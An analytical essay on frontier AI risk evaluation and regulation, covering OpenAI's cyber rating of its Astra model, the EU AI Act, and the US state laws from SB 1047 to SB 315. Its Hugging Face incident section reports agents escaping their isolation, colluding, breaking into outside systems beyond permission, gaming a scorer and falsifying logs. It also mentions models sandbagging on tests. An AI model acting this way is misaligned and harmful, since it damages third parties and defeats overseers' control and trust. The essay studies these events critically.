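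A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have come across those flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two other flaws that nobody had reported. When experts tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

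This is much stronger evidence of ability than an exam score, but OpenAI itself had to judge whether those systems amounted to "many" critical systems. The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which is some reason to take it seriously, but OpenAI could also profit from a reputation for having the most capable model.

OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol does not measure marginal risk. To measure it, testers would need to know what skilled attackers can achieve without Astra and how much Astra helps defenders, who can use the same ability to find and fix flaws first. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

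A company may still release a model rated "Critical". OpenAI judged its safeguards for Astra good enough for release, but restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests written to get around its rules, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

Carlsmith listed hacking among the abilities that bring power, so Astra's results make his premise about capable systems more plausible. The results are not evidence that Astra would seek power or that a cyberattack could end civilisation.

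### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a test of hacking ability led to a real attack. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible.

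OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in its research systems, and began leaving messages for one another. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gaining control of parts of its systems and obtaining some private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

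Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Early accounts suggested that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who works there, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the hidden codes, but predicted that the scorer would reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

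The incident resembles Carlsmith's example of a system that hacks into other computers to do its job better. Nobody had told the agents to get passwords or take control of servers, but doing so was useful for their goal. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might help the whole group. The incident is better evidence for instrumental convergence than simulated players hiding ramps, because the agents broke into real systems that belonged to other people.

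It also shows why GPT-4o's sensible answer to Thorstad's question about curing cancer was weak evidence. Several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside what they were allowed to do, and then took part. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents under the same pressure called the attack unethical and refused to join.

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for a severe loss of control. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, have a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and operate where it has the opportunity. In July all three were present to some degree. OpenAI had partly created the opportunity by running the tests without many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. In later experiments, it found that its normal product setup could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also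 calculated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for.

The International AI Safety Report, which uses evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI agents could not operate alone for long enough to cause a severe loss of control, because they lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from simple errors. That judgement now needs qualifying, because hundreds of agents that shared their work kept an attack going for days, although individual agents still made mistakes and got in one another's way.

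Still, the agents were trying to score well on a test and did not try to take lasting control of anything beyond it. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs once it noticed the activity. The loss of control was brief and local, and any damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The incident makes a permanent loss of control somewhat easier to imagine, but it cannot show how likely one is.

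The incident is also mixed evidence about whether people correct such failures in time. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some training for two weeks and tightened its security. But one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

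Outsiders could check only part of this account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and permission to run the models involved.

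### From test results to real behaviour

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it is in practice. A model may score too high because its training data contained the answers, or too low because the testers did not give it the right tools or because it failed at a point where a human accomplice could easily have helped.

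A low score is even harder to interpret if the model recognises the test, as leading models now regularly do. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. An applicant-screening tool would behave better during an audit only if its maker designed it to.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test in which an agent with a very hard task could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of runs that simulated the original test. Astra never tried, which is a large improvement, but the test cannot rule out a low rate of attempts. If Astra had made no attempt in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 such agents would make about 300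 attempts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

OpenAI defined "Critical", designed most of the published tests, decided that Astra met the definition and judged its safeguards sufficient. Other developers have similar powers over their own models. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary.

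Developers are well placed to do much of the testing because they have full access to the model and can examine it before anyone else uses it. But they lose money if a result delays a release, and thresholds contain words such as "many" and "meaningfully" that developers can interpret in their own favour. The provider of a hiring tool has similar discretion over acceptable risk under the EU's AI Act. If that provider judges badly, it may harm thousands of applicants, whereas a bad judgement about a model that can attack critical systems could harm people who have no dealings with the company.

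Independent testers could reduce the conflict of interest, provided they choose their own tests and can publish unwelcome results. Someone would still have to judge how much help to a would-be attacker is too much, and the Cambridge trial shows that even measuring that help can be hard.

### Harms that have no threshold

Scenario tests are useful for disasters that depend on a particular ability, but much less useful for Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. Bengio and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so widely that they no longer make the important decisions. They mainly analyse the active kind.

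They do discuss related harms elsewhere as "systemic risks", by which they mean risks from the widespread use of AI. EU lawmakers use the term differently. Early studies suggest that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its answers without enough scrutiny. No laboratory test of a model can establish when such reliance becomes dangerous for a whole society, because the same model might do far more harm in a country where officials have stopped checking its advice than in one where they still check it.

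A government could instead look for warning signs in organisations, such as how often benefits officers overrule an AI recommendation that is wrong, or whether a hospital can still function when its AI systems are down. Measuring these each year would show whether people were losing the ability to do without AI, but not how much of that ability a society can lose before the damage becomes permanent. Kasirzadeh does not answer that question either.

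## The European Union: rules for uses, then rules for models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and another for the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, originally proposed only the rules for uses. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 combined bans with a system of checks adapted from product safety law. Under that law, the maker of a lift has to show that it can carry people safely, and the draft would have required something similar of the maker of a hiring tool.

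According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act*, the draft act banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and allowed a wide range of high-risk uses under certain conditions. This approach works well if a system has a recognisable purpose. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, unanimously adopted its position on the draft in December 2022, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, a chatbot with no single purpose.

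### The argument over foundation models

Legislators called the models behind such products *foundation models*, and later general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for them, and on 14 June 2023 it approved its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). A new article, highlighted in Fortune's *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023), would have made developers assess and reduce a model's risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before releasing it. The list did not include extinction, but developers would also have had to design models for "corrigibility", according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). AI safety researchers use that word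 for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

Three months later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the Statement on AI Risk aloud to Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She also called for the quick adoption of the AI Act, proposed an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and praised seven US companies for agreeing to voluntary safety rules. But she did not argue for any particular duty on models, so her speech is weak evidence that fear of extinction produced the rules that followed.

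France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models. In a joint paper of 18 November 2023, they argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, according to TechInformed. They also objected to "un-tested norms". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, with penalties only after repeated breaches. The three governments also had companies to protect, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and had pressed for lighter rules.

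Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the work in Parliament, did not want to leave the matter to later, secondary rules. A parliamentary official told Euractiv (2023) that the joint paper was "a declaration of war". A group of AI experts warned the German government against dropping foundation models from the law.

The three governments had a point about hiring, where the harm depends heavily on how an employer uses the software. Their argument is weaker when many products share one faulty model. It is weaker still for hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had used them.

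Parliament and Council reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It kept sorting systems by use and added parallel rules for general-purpose models, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes. Parliament got binding duties for models, and the three governments got a code that companies could use to show compliance. Parliament endorsed the result by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

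### The legal meaning of systemic risk

The heaviest duties on models apply only to those with systemic risk. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
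- It can spread at scale through the products and companies that depend on the model.

The definition is broad enough to include a civilisational catastrophe, but it could also include widespread discrimination if that came from abilities specific to the most advanced models.

Financial regulators also use the term "systemic risk", for failures that spread from one bank to another. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, notes that financial systemic risks have well-documented examples, such as the 2008 mortgage crisis, whereas those of AI are speculative and diffuse. He argues that the Act uses the term to cover uncertainty about what these models will do. Article 3 defines risk in general as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody has a reliable probability for the worst outcomes.

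High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so the best model of its time qualifies even if it turns out to be harmless. The threshold also rises as models improve, whether or not society has become better at dealing with the older ones.

### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Legislators also wanted a test that a company could apply without deciding what counts as advanced. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication).

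Engineers often estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold. The extra text may improve the model a little, but the model does not suddenly become dangerous at that point.

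The compute threshold is useful mainly because companies plan their training runs and can tell beforehand whether they will cross it, as Pinsent Masons points out. A test of hacking ability, by contrast, can be run only once there is a working model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

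The threshold creates only a presumption, so a company can contest it. Under guidelines from July 2025, the company must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission can change the threshold if better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

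Carey objects that this sorting is all or nothing, although the Act is supposed to match duties to the size of the risk. The classification is all or nothing, but the duties can still vary somewhat with the risk, since a company that finds little risk has less to reduce.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places four extra duties on a company whose model has systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

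Article 55 does not list the risks that a company has to look for. Independent experts filled much of that gap in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter tells companies to consider four risks for every model with systemic risk:

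- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The first three resemble the scenarios that frontier developers already tested for. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) gives loss of control and harm to fundamental rights as examples of the same legal category, and developers must consider both.

A company that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Carey complains that the Act leaves private companies to work out much of what systemic risk means. This creates the same conflict of interest as when OpenAI decides whether its own model is "Critical", although the Commission can now demand the evidence and run its own evaluation.

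The model rules have another gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, and excludes those used for research and development before then. Article 55 may therefore not cover the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The article mentions risks from a model's "development", but it applies only to models that the Act covers. A legislator worried about loss of control would have reason to apply the duties before a model reaches the market.

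### What triggers duties for a hiring tool and a frontier model

| | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended use in recruitment, listed in Annex III | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Does the purpose matter? | Yes | No |
| Does training computation matter? | No | Yes |
| How to avoid the extra duties | The provider decides that an exception applies, then documents and registers this | The provider must persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk |
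| Main enforcer | Usually a national authority | The AI Office, part of the Commission |
| Duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if training it took very little computation. The law presumes that a model above the computation threshold has systemic risk, whatever its owner sells it for, unless the owner successfully contests this. If a company builds a hiring tool on such a model, both sets of rules apply.

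Carey identifies a gap between the rules for uses and the rules for models. Suppose a company builds a personal assistant on a frontier model, and tens of millions of people come to depend on its advice. The model's developer has to consider systemic risk, but the assistant's maker may have few duties beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI, because giving general advice is not a listed high-risk use. A fault that appears only in the finished product could therefore affect a whole society without the stricter rules for products applying.

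### The 2026 postponement

The duties for hiring tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained power to enforce the model rules. On 27 July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. The Omnibus simplified some procedures but left the core requirements in place, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

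Legislators gave mostly practical reasons for the new timetable, though it could suggest that they had come to see frontier models as the more urgent danger. The European Commission cited implementation problems that had emerged in consultations during 2025. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, says the delay is meant to allow time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement.

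The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows the relevant standards. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes European standards bodies as still developing them. A standard could set out which tests the maker of a hiring tool should run and what records it should keep. Without one, the maker has to work this out from general legal wording. Even the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when the EU published the Omnibus, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

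That explanation is credible but incomplete. The Act let frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice until a standard was ready, and legislators could have tried something similar for high-risk systems, though it would have been harder because those systems range from exam software to border control and come from far more companies. The Omnibus also aimed to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). So legislators weighed the cost to business against earlier protection for applicants, even if they never compared discrimination with extinction.

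The same law also added a ban on a particular use. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The maximum for breaking the model rules is €15 million or 3 per cent (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher fine for a use suggests that legislators did not simply rank the risks of models above the risks of uses.

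The reason for the delay makes little difference to a person whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects in 2027. Data protection and discrimination law will still apply, but most of the AI Act's duties for that tool will not yet be in force.

### The first enforcement of the model rules

The Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

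In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

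Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported on 2 December that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable, because OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

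In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control. Arab48 cautions that the Commission's requests do not prove that any company broke the law. The requests show that the Commission is using its powers, but it is too early to tell whether this makes models safer.

### Criticism from both directions

Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the Act did too little about catastrophe. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written in mid-2023, he argued that classifying applications across every sector would do little to prevent extinction or other AI disasters and would hold back AI's benefits. He wanted lawmakers to start with the gravest risks, and noted that NASA spends about $150 million a year tracking large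 asteroids even though a collision is unlikely.

Frank's criticism predates the deal of December 2023. Article 55 now requires developers to look for large-scale dangers whatever a model's purpose, and the Code specifically includes loss of control among the dangers to consider. The criticism still applies to the high-risk list, which would not identify a dangerous model with no listed use. It also partly applies to the model rules, as long as a company can run a dangerous model internally without placing it on the market.

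Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes the opposite complaint in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to make documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and to present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He notes that the Commission's 2021 documents did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, but that in 2023 von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the industry's voluntary rules.

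His account of the speech is accurate but leaves out that she also urged legislators to adopt the binding Act quickly. He gives no evidence for his claim that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later. The negotiations also fit his theory badly. The governments that wanted to spare model developers from binding rules insisted that the risks lay in applications, which is the opposite of emphasising extinction. The final Act kept the rules for hiring and policing and imposed extra duties on the companies whose leaders had signed the statement.

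Kayser-Bril's argument is stronger on what politicians notice. In the AI part of her speech, von der Leyen quoted a warning about extinction but never mentioned discrimination, which the law she was praising had addressed from the start. To find out whether the warning changed the Act, historians would need records of what the negotiators gave up and why. Experiments on whether such warnings distract the public cannot show this.

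## US states: from the veto of SB 1047 to the frontier AI laws

The European Union put its rules for AI uses and AI models into a single law. US states usually pass these as separate bills, which makes it easier to see who supports each kind. The sharpest dispute was in California in 2024, over SB 1047, which covered only the largest models.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The computation threshold was ten times the EU's. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens (10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) = 1.7 × 10¹³). The bill also covered adapted versions of these models if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

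SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks, or crimes by AI acting alone, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

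None of these duties depended on what customers did with the model. The bill would not have covered a hiring tool built on a small model, however unfairly the tool treated applicants.

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, and one of its co-sponsors was an organisation linked to the Center for AI Safety, which had published the Statement on AI Risk. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the Statement on AI Risk, so Kayser-Bril could cite the company's opposition as evidence that executives prefer warning of extinction to accepting laws based on those warnings, but Anthropic's support does not fit that account.

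Opponents said the bill would slow innovation and help the largest companies at the expense of smaller ones. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, was among the most vocal (Fortune, 2024). Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to target particular harms instead, such as deepfake pornography. Critics also thought the bill's "reasonable care" standard would force developers to be confident that nobody could use their models to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that the standard did not demand certainty and that existing law already applied it to AI developers.

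Wiener called the bill "light-touch". He argued mainly that the companies themselves admitted the risks were real, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. In August he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### The veto and the sponsors' answer

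Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the key question was whether to regulate a model based on the cost and computation needed to develop it or on "the system's actual risks". He objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the use involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

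In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener mocked Newsom for complaining in his veto message that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. But the two complaints are compatible, because a threshold can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Newsom also had a point about specialised models, since software that designs toxic compounds might need far less computation than a chatbot. But the obvious remedy, regulating those models too, would have made the bill stricter.

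Newsom's argument about high-risk settings resembles the one that France, Germany and Italy had made against the EU's rules for models, and it has the same weakness. It is persuasive for discrimination but much less so for the harms that SB 1047 covered. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous even if most customers use it for emails, because a single customer could use it for an attack. The setting in which a model will be used is also unknown when training begins, which is when the bill's first duties would have applied.

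Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that policies against algorithmic discrimination concern a meaningfully different set of systems from other AI policies, so lawmakers need different criteria for deciding what each law covers. On that view, Newsom judged SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, by a test suited to hiring software.

The two men also disagreed about evidence. Newsom wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped write it. His office also cited a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that dangerous groups would get hold of AI. But the survey measured opinion, and the Cambridge laboratory trial and the tests of GPT-6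 Astra were still one to two years away, so Newsom was right that the evidence was thin.

But Newsom also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not say how much evidence would be enough. In the month before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI.

### The working group's report

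Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to lead a group of experts. The group set out its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) and took no position on any particular bill. Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about how seriously to take existential risk, both reviewed the draft, although reviewing a report does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

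Bommasani and colleagues wanted lawmakers to consider not only harms that had already happened but also simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, because the science of testing AI was still immature. They acknowledged that experts disagree about the probability of severe and irreversible harm, and did not estimate it themselves. Instead, they recommended policies that would produce better evidence, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers, allowing outside evaluation and reporting incidents to the government.

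Incident reports would help with both kinds of risk, because regulators can learn from them about harms they did not think to list in advance, but companies may not file them. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance has been low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They also discuss the criticism that transparency does not compensate anyone for a harm or prevent the next one.

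The group largely sided with Wiener on the question at the centre of the veto. It described thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and training computation as perhaps the "most attractive option", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025). It cautioned against thresholds based on features of the developer, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies.

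The group did not cover AI's effects on jobs and the environment or the full range of ways people can misuse AI. Its support for computation thresholds therefore applies to frontier models, not to software used in hiring.

### SB 53 and the definition of a catastrophe

Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties do not depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. Newsom praised the law's balance between safety and growth in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) but did not mention his earlier objection. The working group may have changed his mind about thresholds, or the strictness of SB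 1047 may always have bothered him more.

SB 53 imposes lighter duties than SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harms. SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and then do what they have described. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the law sets no particular standard for what they disclose. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments for each new model, while smaller ones have to publish only basic information. Revenue is a feature of the developer, so this threshold fits poorly with the working group's advice.

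SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
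- escapes the control of its developer or user

A court could apply this definition without anyone having to estimate the probability of extinction. A developer that takes the law seriously will still look for some of the abilities an extinction scenario would need. But 51 serious injuries are enough to meet the definition, and its $1 billion damage threshold is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Because the thresholds are this low, a legislator who thought the risk of extinction was zero could still vote for SB 53.

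The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, which is a rough test of marginal risk. Because the definition requires a single incident, it leaves out Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. If hiring tools wrongly rejected a million people over several years, SB 53 would not apply, even if their lost wages far exceeded $1 billion.

California went further than the EU in regulating models that developers use only internally. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from these models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of this risk.

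The rules for reporting incidents are narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In most cases the incident must have caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. An attack that takes data but injures nobody, like the one on Hugging Face, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could therefore miss the kind of early warning the working group wanted it to collect.

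To reduce opposition, legislators removed independent audits from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Anthropic supported the bill, but two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

### New York and Illinois

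New York amended its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, along similar lines. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical.

| Law | Trigger | Harm defined | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms; yearly audit | None, because Newsom vetoed it |
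| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

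The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restored the audits that California had dropped. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. This gives auditors much better access than outsiders had to the Hugging Face investigation.

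However, the audit covers compliance with the law and does not require a separate test of the model. The developer still writes the framework and sets its capability thresholds. If the developer sets a threshold too high but follows its framework, the auditor might find nothing wrong.

Few legislators objected, and the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026). Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer would find it costly to avoid all three. California and Illinois bar their cities from making their own rules for frontier models. New York's law does not address local rules, and this omission may matter for the ban that the New York City Council was considering in October 2026.

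### Colorado's law on high-risk uses

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulated AI by its use, regardless of the model's size. It covered high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, and would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law resembled the EU's rules for high-risk uses.

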